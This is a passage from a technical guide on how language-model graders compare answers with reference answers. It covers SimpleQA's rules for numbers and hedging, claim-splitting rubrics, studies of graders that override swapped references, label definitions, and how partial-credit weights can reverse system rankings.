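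- right answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
- numbers that were approximately right
- claims that the information does not exist or is hard to find
- hedges and soft refusals

The original rule for numbers required an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so the tolerance depended on how the reference was written. Answers of 115k and 124k both passed against a reference of "120k", but an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle failed against a reference of 2,111,578.

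The revised references state an acceptable range, which for the castle is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities still need an exact match. Medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and those above 10,000 get about 5%. The new rule can be stricter than the old one. The revised prompt's example gives 120k a range of 118k to 122k, which excludes 115k and 124k. On the same 1,073 questions, adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4, although the model had not improved.

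Haas and colleagues also changed the treatment of hedging. An answer that offers "Malia and Sasha", "Malia and Jackie" and "Joey and Malia" without choosing is labeled Incorrect under the original prompt and Not attempted under the revised one. An answer that mentions several candidates can be Correct only if it eventually commits to the right one.

Finally, the revised prompt tells the grader to assess only the part of a response that directly answers the question and to ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference. An answer that names the right governor of Assam therefore isn't marked down for adding the dates of his term. False additions can also go unpenalized. If Answer A went on to claim that the whole Wall was gone by morning, it would still be Correct because the reference doesn't mention demolition. A grade of Correct means that the answer matches the reference, but not necessarily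 that everything in it is true.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* says that the research organisation still uses Google's revised grading prompt in its own runs of the benchmark, but reports only the share of correct answers. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling the tested models that wrong guesses carry no penalty. Given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI re-evaluated, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to under 1% after the change. A label such as Not attempted can therefore depend as much on the wording of the question as on what the model knows.

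### Rules for matching an answer to the reference

The SimpleQA prompts include rules for most cases that a reference-based grader will encounter. The table lists each rule and the decision it leaves to the developer.

| Difference from the reference | Rule in the SimpleQA prompts | What the developer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Only the meaning counts | Whether a vaguer term, such as "November 1989" for "9 November 1989", is close enough |
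| Spelling | A misspelt name passes if it is clearly the same name | Whether spelling is part of the task |
| Units | A missing unit is fine if the question specifies it | Whether to accept conversions, such as miles for kilometres |
| Rounding | Last significant figure (original) or a stated range (revised) | The width of the range for each kind of number |
| Extra detail | Ignored unless it contradicts the reference | Whether a false addition should cost anything |
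| Missing detail | Fine if the question did not ask for it | Which parts of a long reference are essential |
| Hedging | The answer must commit to one candidate (revised) | Whether a hedged right answer deserves full credit |

The examples in a prompt should agree with its rules. In one example from the original SimpleQA prompt, the question is about a person's height in metres, the reference answer is "1.73 m", and "1.75" is accepted. The example is meant to show that an answer may omit the unit, but 1.75 breaks the prompt's rule that a number must match the reference to the last significant figure. A grader that follows this example could accept small numerical errors.

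A shorter prompt, in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), covers both paraphrase and missing detail by requiring the final answer to be "semantically equivalent to the REFERENCE with respect to the QUESTION". Answer B omits the reason given in the reference, so it is not equivalent for the two-part question, but it would be if the question were only "When did the Berlin Wall open?"

An equivalence test gives only a yes or no, and some developers will want finer distinctions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) have the grader choose among five relations between an answer and the reference: equivalent, more specific and consistent, coarser, partial, or different. The first two count as a match. "November 1989" is coarser than the reference date, answer B is partial, and answer D is different.

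A dataset may also supply several references for one question. The prompt must then specify whether a correct answer needs all of them or only one. An answer naming Barack Obama's daughters needs both "Malia" and "Sasha", but either "USA" or "United States" is enough to name the country. If both kinds of list appear in the prompt as plain text separated by commas, the grader has to guess whether every item is required.

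Lists of alternative answers are rarely complete. Feng and colleagues compared exact matching with human judgments on 141 answers. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 right ones. An exact match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, while a failed match is only weak evidence that it is wrong. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) relies on this asymmetry to grade answers to search questions with a cascade like the one in UK AISI's Inspect.

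A model grader can recognise paraphrases of the reference answers, but it may reject a correct answer that the references omit. In 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a yes-or-no grader given only the references wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66. Most of these rejections occurred where the references were incomplete.

### Splitting a long reference into claims

A reference of several sentences contains more than one fact, and an answer may get only some of them right. One solution is to split the reference into a list of claims and check the answer against each one.

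*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses reference answers to grade responses to open-ended questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. The universities publish expected answers but no marking scheme that a program could apply, so a Portuguese-language model, Sabiá-4, split each expected answer into yes-or-no criteria. The same model then graded each response using the question and the criteria, giving a verdict and a short justification for each criterion. The score is the share of criteria met, on a scale from 0 to 10.

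One question asks about the role of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in muscle contraction. The expected answer is that ATP supplies energy for detaching the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 turned this into three criteria:

- ATP supplies energy for the process.
- The response mentions the detachment of the cross-bridges.
- The response names actin and myosin.

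A response that calls ATP an energy source and names both proteins, but omits the detachment, meets two of the three criteria and scores 6.67. That seems generous, since the detachment is the main point of the expected answer. With equal weights, naming the proteins earns as much credit as explaining what ATP does to them.

The Berlin Wall reference shows what happens if the claims are too small. It could yield four.

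| Claim | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall opened on 9 November 1989. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An official made an announcement. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The announcement was that new travel rules applied at once. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The announcement was a mistake. | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score | 4/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0/4 |

Answer C now ties with answer B, which is correct but incomplete. C earns its point for mentioning an announcement, even though it invents the content. Keeping the cause as a single claim removes this credit, so B scores 1/2 and C scores 0. Each claim should be large enough to deserve credit on its own. A list of claims also measures only which parts of the reference an answer includes, so the prompt needs a separate check for statements that contradict the reference.

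Two people graded 55 of the BLUEX v2 responses with the same criteria, which gave 200 verdicts to compare. They agreed on 94.5% of them (kappa 0.82). The model grader agreed with one person on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). Its most common error was to accept a criterion that people rejected. Santos and colleagues prefer leniency to excessive strictness in a benchmark that ranks models, but it can also distort a ranking if it helps vague answers more than precise ones.

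The human reviewers worked from Sabiá-4's criteria, so the kappa measures how well the grader applies those criteria, not whether they capture the official answers. The grader does not receive the official answer either, so it cannot detect a missing or distorted criterion. A person who knows the subject can check for these errors by comparing each list of claims with its reference answer.

### When a reference helps and when it harms

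Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, measured how a reference answer affects grading. They used 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task, with one answer in each pair known to be better. Six models scored each answer separately, with or without a model-written reference. A grader was right if it scored the better answer higher by about half a point or more, and smaller differences counted as ties.

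Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the reference, with instructions not to change the answer's meaning. The references stayed the same. The table gives the graders' accuracy in percent.

| Grader | Original answers, no reference | Original answers, reference | Rewritten answers, no reference | Rewritten answers, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
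| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | 69.81 | 60.94 | 60.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | 73.98 | 59.72 | 58.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.52 | 70.64 | 56.72 | 56.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.62 | 72.62 | 62.10 | 60.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.32 | 72.89 | 64.31 | 59.81 |
| o4-mini | 73.58 | 76.33 | 64.90 | 63.90 |

Seeing the reference helped all six graders on the original answers, by up to 4.7 points, but hurt all six on the rewritten answers, though only DeepSeek-R1 lost more than two points. Most of the drop on the rewritten answers came from the rewriting itself, which lowered the graders' performance by 6 to 11 points even when they saw no reference. Some of that drop may not be grading error, because the weaker answer may really have improved if the rewriting carried facts from the reference into it.

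A second experiment isolates the effect of style. The graders looked for errors in solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, using the official solution as the reference. Li and colleagues rewrote flawed solutions in the style of the official one while trying to keep their quality constant. In 55% of cases, GPT-4o mini then missed errors that it had previously found, compared with 8% for solutions that were not rewritten. The graders seem to have treated phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" as signs of rigour. Telling the grader to compare content and ignore similar wording is a sensible precaution, although Li and colleagues did not test it.

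References can also mislead when a task has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had graders look for errors in summaries of news articles. Showing the grader the article raised its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A grader given only the reference summary did no better than one given neither text. Balanced accuracy, on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.552 with the summary and 0.565 without it. Two good summaries can include different facts, so a difference from the reference is weak evidence of an error. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. It works well for the Berlin Wall question, but to grade a summary of a history of the Wall, the grader needs the history itself.

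### Graders that overrule the reference

The knowledge a grader gained in training may conflict with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones to test whether graders would grade by the reference or by their own knowledge.

One of Lee and colleagues' questions is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. For each question, they generated two candidate answers, one agreeing with each reference, which gives four pairings of answer and reference.

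| Reference | Candidate answer | Right grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The last two grades look absurd to anyone who knows the story, but the test measures agreement with the reference, whatever it happens to be. Accuracy for each kind of reference is the average of two shares:

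accuracy = (share of matching answers accepted + share of non-matching answers rejected) / 2

The main measure is the accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A grader that follows its reference has a gap near zero.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 graders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four datasets. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA (facts about named entities) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, where some answers change over time. A *random swap* replaced the reference answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as one person's name with another's. A *plausible swap* replaced it with a wrong answer, written by GPT-5, that a person might believe. The main experiments used the original SimpleQA grading prompt.

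The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, in percent. The last two columns split the accuracy with swapped references into its two parts.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Rejected the original answer, as it should | Accepted the swapped answer, as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
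| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, whether or not they matched the swapped reference. It rejected 85.5% of the answers that did not match and 86.0% of those that did, so matching the reference made almost no difference to the grade. Qwen-3-4B-think, a version trained to reason before it replies, had the opposite problem. It accepted most answers that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted 76% of the original answers, which were true but contradicted that reference. Llama-3.3-70B usually accepted the true answer and rejected the one that matched the swapped reference, so it graded by its own knowledge more often than by the reference.

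Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, with GPT-4o falling only from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ. This is reassuring in practice, because a real mistake in an answer key is more likely to be a nearby date or a related name than a random one.

Other experiments support the explanation that the grader's own knowledge causes these failures. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the grader itself had given, the gap almost vanished, so the grader could follow the instructions when the reference matched its own answer. Swapping in a famous person caused larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one. Questions about fast-changing facts caused smaller gaps than questions about permanent ones, probably because models learn changing facts less strongly during training.

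One possible remedy is to tell the grader to follow the reference. Lee and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference and the question. They also tried adding examples with swapped references, asking for reasoning before the grade, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned grades. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points (lower is better).

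| Prompt for GPT-4o | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Examples with swaps | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning first | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning and majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction is worth including because it reduced the gap in every column, though a large gap remained. Reasoning first reduced the gap for plausible swaps and on PopQA but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ.

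The Mowgli question shows how reasoning can make grading worse. The reference and the candidate answer were both Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong, that the candidate repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It then graded the candidate's answer Incorrect, although it matched the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which asking for reasoning had turned a right grade into a wrong one, and all 50 contained an explicit override of the reference.

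### Whether better models follow the reference

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem. Their evidence on model size is mixed but broadly supports this. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap grew from 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57.6 for the 72B version, but shrank from 48.0 to 41.1 between the small and large versions of Llama-3.1.

Their own results for reasoning models suggest the opposite. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap was 49.3 points for Qwen-3-30B and 13.8 for the version trained to reason. For the 4B model, reasoning training reduced the gap only from 44.3 to 40.0. Such training appears to help when the model is large enough, and asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning did not have the same effect. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is weaker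 evidence, since the two differ in much more than reasoning.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic in *Task Matters*. They compared GPT-4o's grades with human grades on 50 answers, many of which followed a passage containing false information. The average kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between people. One question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being graded agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

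A later version of the paper adds GPT-5.2 and warns that stronger models may make biased grading worse. But Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions, not on grading, and only some of the results suggest that it would overrule a reference. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that conflicted with its knowledge. That resembles a grader overruling its reference. When it had to answer from memory and ignore the passage, a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. A grader that followed the text this readily would stick to a plausible reference even if it was wrong.

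Feng and colleagues identified 26 answers that were factually right but that the dataset's reference-based labels marked as incorrect. When graders built on 2026 models were given only the references, their average scores for these answers were between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence that the graders mostly followed the references, but the sample is small, and the graders may have had little knowledge of their own about these questions.

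These results make GPT-5's small gaps a better guide to current reasoning graders than GPT-4o's large ones, but a new grader still needs the test. Fifty questions with four pairings each require only 200 grading requests. The two pairings with a swapped reference need separate scores, because their average can hide the fact that a grader accepts or rejects everything.

### When the reference is wrong

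A grader that disagrees with its reference answer is sometimes factually right. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have real problems, such as ambiguous wording or sources that disagree. Older datasets can be much worse. In EVOUNA, a collection of model answers to trivia and search questions, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually right, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong. A grader that strictly follows every reference will reproduce these errors.

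If the grader silently corrects errors in the reference answer, some grades measure agreement with the reference and others measure agreement with the grader, and nobody can tell which is which. The grader may also replace a correct fact with an outdated one if the reference is newer than its training data. Correcting the reference defeats tests that use false references on purpose, for example to check whether a model answers from a fictional document.

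The grader can also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had graders answer each question themselves and use their own answer as the reference. This improved grading when the grader's answer was right and worsened it when the answer was wrong, because the grader then penalised candidate answers that may have been right.

A better arrangement is to have the grader record its doubts separately from the grade. Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, offers a model for this. It fills in a form whose fields keep the comparison with the reference apart from the check of the facts:

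1. A model writes search queries from the question alone, and a second request condenses the Wikipedia passages into a short note. The candidate answer plays no part, so it can't influence which evidence turns up.
2. The grader records how the answer relates to the references, whether the note supports it, and what the grader's own knowledge suggests. It also marks any false statement about the very thing the question asks.
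3. A program calculates the score. A match with the reference earns full marks. Without a match, the note decides. The grader's own knowledge counts only if the answer differs from the references and the note is silent. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the result to a quarter, even for an answer that matches.

On 384 answers with human labels, FactForm's use of outside evidence reduced the average number of points taken away from right answers to 0.082, from 0.198 for a yes-or-no grader that saw only the references. It also raised the average given to wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073.

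FactForm's final score overrides the references when the note contradicts them. A developer who wants to grade strictly by the reference can keep the separate fields but base the grade on only one of them. Suppose someone mistyped the year in the Berlin Wall reference as 1988. Answer A, which is right, would then produce the following result.

| Field | Instruction to the grader | Result for answer A |
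|---|---|---|
| Grade | Compare the answer with the reference only. Treat the reference as correct even if you disagree with it. | Incorrect |
| Reference problem | State whether the reference seems wrong, outdated or incomplete, and why. This does not change the grade. | Yes: the Wall opened in 1989, not 1988 |

Some prompts have the grader replace the grade with a label when the reference looks broken, but a separate field keeps both the grade and the warning. A person can then check each flagged reference against a source. If the reference is wrong, the developer corrects it and regrades every answer to that question, including answers that raised no flag. Answer C, for example, gives the year as 1988, which matches the typing error in the reference, so its date would have looked right.

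The extra field may also make graders overrule the reference less often, because they can report a problem with the reference there. Lee and colleagues did not include such a field in any of their prompts, so this is only a plausible guess. A developer can check it by running the swap test with and without the field. When the references are swapped, a grader that uses the field properly should report many more reference problems but still grade by the reference it was given.

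## Choosing the labels and drawing the lines between them

A grader has to report its verdict in a fixed form, such as a choice between Correct and Incorrect. A third label, Partially Correct, separates incomplete answers from wrong ones, and a numeric scale allows finer distinctions. The table shows the grades the four Berlin Wall answers might get under each scheme.

| Scale | Possible result | What it records | What it loses |
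|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | A is Correct; B, C and D are Incorrect | Whether the answer is fully right | The difference between an incomplete answer and a false one |
| Three labels | A is Correct, B is Partially Correct, C and D are Incorrect | Whether an imperfect answer still has some value | How much is missing, and whether an Incorrect answer is false or merely beside the point |
| Score from 0 to 10 | A gets 10, B gets 5, C gets 1, D gets 0 | A finer order | The reason for the score, since a 5 could mean half missing or half false |

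### How many labels to use

Language models tend to agree less with human graders as the number of labels grows. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers to science questions using two, three or five labels. With two labels, Correct and Incorrect, the model matched the human label 76% of the time, and kappa was 0.51. With five labels, which added verdicts such as Contradictory and Irrelevant, it matched 57% of the time, and kappa was 0.34. Some of the fall in accuracy is automatic because more labels leave more room for disagreement, but kappa, which allows for chance agreement, fell too.

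The grader's most common error was to confuse Correct with Partially Correct, in both directions. It also often gave Partially Correct to answers that people had labelled Irrelevant.

Repeating the grading helped only a little. Deng and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer and kept the answers on which enough runs agreed. With five labels, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1%, but left only 54% of the answers with a grade. Even when all ten runs gave the same label, people had often chosen a different one, so most of the disagreement between the grader and people did not come from random variation between runs.

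Two other studies give opposite advice about the middle label. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had graders check long research reports against criteria written by experts. Agreement with people, measured by macro-F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with the labels Satisfied, Partially Satisfied and Not Satisfied. It rose to 0.72–0.76 when the researchers counted every Partially Satisfied as Not Satisfied. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell systems apart.

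*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping three levels. Its graders scored models' use of software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1, and reducing the scale to two levels completely changed which graders looked best. But the reduction replaced a grader's 0.5 with either 0 or 1, whichever was closer to the reference score. Graders that often chose 0.5 therefore gained the most, which largely explains the new ranking.

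Both studies merged existing verdicts into two labels instead of asking the graders again with only two to choose from. Merging automatically removes some disagreements, so neither result shows which labels a prompt should offer. Offering three labels has a practical advantage, because a developer can merge them into two later but can't split two into three. Two labels are enough when a question has a single short answer, which leaves little room for partial success.

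For numeric scales, the evidence favours fewer steps. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and several models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' scores agreed most closely with people's on the 0–5 scale. The items ranged from chatbot answers to toxic statements, so the result may not hold for grading accuracy against a reference answer.

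### Definitions that fit every answer

If the middle label is loosely defined, it can be unclear how to grade even ordinary answers. Inspect offers only Correct and Incorrect by default, but developers can turn on partial credit, which UK AISI describes as being for answers that are close but not entirely right. Under that description, it's unclear whether answer B should get partial credit.

A better definition starts from the reference answer. The developer divides it into essential points, which the question asks for, and minor points, which are everything else. For the Berlin Wall question, the essential points are again the date and the cause, while the detail that an official made the announcement is minor.

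| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Correct | States every essential point and contradicts nothing in the reference. |
| Partially Correct | States at least one essential point and contradicts none of them, but omits another essential point or contradicts a minor one. |
| Incorrect | States no essential point, or contradicts one. |

Asking three questions in order shows that each answer gets exactly one label:

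1. Does the answer contradict an essential point? If so, it is Incorrect.
2. If not, does it state any essential point? If it states none, it is Incorrect.
3. If it states at least one, does it omit another or contradict a minor point? If so, it is Partially Correct. Otherwise it is Correct.

| Answer | Essential points stated | Essential points contradicted | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Date and cause | None | Correct |
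| B | Date | None | Partially Correct |
| C | None | Date and cause | Incorrect |
| D | None | None | Incorrect |

C and D are both labeled Incorrect, but C would mislead a reader about the Wall's opening, while D only fails to answer the question. A developer who cares about that difference can split Incorrect into two labels or keep the two middle columns in the grader's output.

### Hard cases

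The definitions also need to handle answers that are less tidy than these four.

| Case | Candidate answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| False minor point | 9 November 1989, after an American reporter mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once. | Partially Correct |
| False detail outside the reference | Sunday 9 November 1989, after an official mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once. | Correct |
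| Missing minor point | 9 November 1989, after a mistaken announcement that new travel rules applied at once. | Correct |
| Several answers at once | 9 November 1989 or 9 November 1990, after an official mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once. | Partially Correct |
| Refusal | I don't know. | Incorrect |

The effect of a false detail on the label depends on which point in the reference it contradicts, if any. The answer "9 November 1989, on orders from Moscow" contradicts an essential point, so it is Incorrect. Calling the reporter American contradicts only a minor point. Calling 9 November 1989 a Sunday, when it was a Thursday, doesn't affect the label because the reference doesn't mention the day of the week.

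For the answer with two dates, the grader should apply the revised SimpleQA prompt's rule on commitment to each point separately, so that the answer earns credit for the cause but not for the date.

A refusal states no essential point, so it is Incorrect by definition. To learn whether a model guesses or admits ignorance, a developer needs a separate label, such as SimpleQA's Not attempted. A partial refusal, such as "9 November 1989, but I don't know why that night", is Partially Correct, like B.

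### Tie-breaks and unusable references

Some answers will fall close to a line between two labels however carefully the developer draws it. The grading prompt published in *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) settles many of these cases in advance. Jarvis is a speech agent that joins meetings and answers questions from a shared document. The prompt compares the agent's answers with reference answers and uses four labels.

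| Label | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | Conveys the fact in the reference, or in any alternative reference |
| PARTIAL | Gives part of the reference but omits something material, answers a neighbouring question, or leans the right way without committing |
| WRONG | Gives a different fact or takes the opposite position |
| GOLD_BROKEN | The reference is unusable, because no correct answer could have matched it |

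The prompt instructs the grader to choose PARTIAL when an answer could fit either CORRECT or PARTIAL. These doubtful answers then all get the lower label, which can reduce the share of CORRECT answers but doesn't affect the combined share of CORRECT and PARTIAL.

The definitions of PARTIAL and WRONG can overlap, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them. The Moscow answer gives part of the reference and also a different fact, so both labels fit. Answer D might also count as PARTIAL if a grader treats how the Wall was built as a neighbouring question. A developer who adapts the prompt should add a rule for contradictions and remove the clause about neighbouring questions, because that clause concerns relevance.

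GOLD_BROKEN is for references that give the grader nothing to compare the answer with, such as a bare citation placeholder, a sentence cut off before the fact, or an answer to some other question. If both GOLD_BROKEN and WRONG seem to fit, the grader must choose GOLD_BROKEN only when no correct answer could have matched the reference. A damaged reference that still contains the needed fact is usable. A reference that is readable but factually wrong still allows a comparison, so the grader should note the error in the separate warning field described earlier.

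Oh and colleagues compared four models. If the grader labeled any model's answer to a question GOLD_BROKEN, meaning the reference was broken, they dropped that question from all four models' totals so that every model was scored on the same questions.

The line between CORRECT and PARTIAL had a large effect on the results. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the model that Jarvis uses had 86.4% of its answers marked CORRECT, 11.0% PARTIAL and 2.6% WRONG. Many of the questions ask for a list, such as the datasets used in a paper, and the model gave only some of the items. The four models' share of CORRECT answers ranged from 77.3% to 86.4%, while their combined share of CORRECT and PARTIAL answers ranged only from 94.6% to 97.4%.

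The same label can also mean different things in different tests. In a live study of Jarvis, the grading prompt allowed PARTIAL for a statement that pointed in the right direction but had a partly wrong number. Oh and colleagues report that 163 of Jarvis's 164 contributions were correct (148) or partially correct (15), and some of those 15 had wrong figures. By the definitions above, a wrong figure on an essential point would be Incorrect.

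### Weighting facts by importance

Graders sometimes reject a good answer because it omits something trivial. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, give the example of a missing software release date when the user wanted to know about a feature. Their prompt has the grader sort the facts in the reference into three kinds:

- **Critical facts** directly address the question, and the answer is much weaker without them.
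- **Supporting facts** add context but aren't strictly necessary.
- **Trivial facts** are optional, and leaving them out costs nothing.

The grader counts the missing facts of each kind, then gives a final score and an explanation. The answer may also include relevant facts that the reference lacks.

Xie and colleagues tested the prompt on 192 answers about the software of Databricks, a data company. A baseline grader matched human judgments on 85.9% of them. Five graders with the new prompt matched on 88.5% to 95.8%, with an average of 92.3%. But the baseline was a customised version of GPT-4o, and the results don't include any of the five graders without the new prompt, so some or all of the improvement may come from the change of model.

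The prompt also leaves the grader to decide how much a missing supporting fact counts against an answer and how to sort the facts. Because the grader sorts them again for each answer, the same fact could be critical for one answer and supporting for the next. It is safer for a person to sort the facts once per question and include the result with the reference. For the Berlin Wall question, the date and the cause would be critical, and the official's role would be supporting. If the reference also mentioned that the press conference was on television, that fact would be trivial.

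### Where graders and people disagree

Graders can agree closely with people when each criterion is narrow and has two labels. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a grader and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. But with only two labels, people and graders have to round a partly met criterion up or down, and they may round differently.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) seem to have run into this problem in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. For each of 100 goals, three experts marked every rubric item as satisfied or not in the research plans, and three model graders did the same. The graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts found a violation, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most of them marked an item as satisfied.

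The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that rejects most items will also reject most of the items that people reject. Goel and colleagues suggest that the graders were stricter than the experts because they treated partial fulfilment differently. Under the grading rules, an item was satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan met seven conditions, including being specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. The experts were given the same conditions and told to be strict, but they generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it at all. The graders may have followed the written definition more closely than the experts did. Before changing the prompt in such a case, the developer should decide whether the definition or the experts' looser practice is the better standard.

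Some graders are stricter than people, but the one that Deng and colleagues tested was more lenient, so a developer has to measure the difference before correcting for it.

Graders also disagree with one another about the middle label. Verma and colleagues published detailed comparisons for the pair of graders that agreed most and the pair that agreed least. About 95% of the disagreements in one pair and about 97% in the other involved a score of 0.5, and one grader gave 0 and the other 1 in less than 1% of all verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the same outputs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.5 in 12.2% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 in 28.2%. Changing the grader can therefore change a system's score even if its answers stay the same.

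Sharper definitions may not make graders agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method that clarifies rubrics without human labels. On a set of summaries, the clarified rubric made the graders agree more with one another but had no detectable effect on their agreement with experts. The graders may have settled on a reading of the rubric that the experts didn't share. Definitions should therefore draw on borderline answers that people have already labelled.

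### Turning labels into a score

To rank systems, developers usually convert the labels into numbers. If w is the credit for a Partially Correct answer, between 0 and 1, a system's score is:

score = 100 × (Correct + w × Partially Correct) / total answers

Inspect sets w, the credit for a Partially Correct answer, to 0.5 by default, and Sharma and colleagues also use 0.5. The choice of w can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X has 60 Correct, 20 Partially Correct and 20 Incorrect answers, while system Y has 50, 45 and 5. X leads by 60 points to 50 if w is 0, but Y leads by 72.5 to 70 if w is 0.5.

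| Credit for Partially Correct | System X | System Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | X |
| 0.4 | 68 | 68 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 70 | 72.5 | Y |
| 1 | 80 | 95 | Y |

X and Y tie when 60 + 20w = 50 + 45w, which gives w = 0.4. The labels don't determine whether w should be above or below 0.4. X is better for someone who needs complete answers, and Y is better for someone who can fill in gaps but would be harmed by a wrong answer.

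Systems sometimes keep the same ranking whether partial answers earn half credit or none. Sharma and colleagues' three research systems stayed in the same order, scoring 67.7%, 66.4% and 56.6% with half credit and 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7% with none. Oh and colleagues' results on COVID-QA, a set of biomedical questions, include a small reversal. Qwen3.6-35B had slightly more CORRECT answers than Qwen3.5-35B (91.7% to 91.5%) but slightly fewer CORRECT and PARTIAL answers combined (97.9% to 98.4%), so half credit puts Qwen3.5-35B ahead. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

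Developers should publish the count of each label next to any score, including any labels for broken references and refusals, so that readers can apply their own value of w. They should also publish the number of answers without a grade. If Inspect can't find a valid verdict in the grader's reply, for example, it leaves the answer unscored and excludes it from the average.

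## Judging relevance without judging accuracy

Under the three labels defined above, answers C and D are both Incorrect. A separate grade for relevance tells them apart.

Relevance is whether an answer addresses the question, and accuracy is whether what it says is right. Either can be high while the other is low.

| | Addresses the question | Does not address the question |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A, and B for the date only | D |
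| **False** | C | "The wall went up in August 1971 as a wooden fence." |

None of the four answers is both false and off the question, so the last cell contains an invented one.

A simple way to judge relevance is to assume everything in the answer is true, then check whether it would fully answer the question. If the Wall had really opened on 9 November 1988 because an official announced an order from Moscow, C would be a complete answer. D is true but doesn't give the date the Wall opened.

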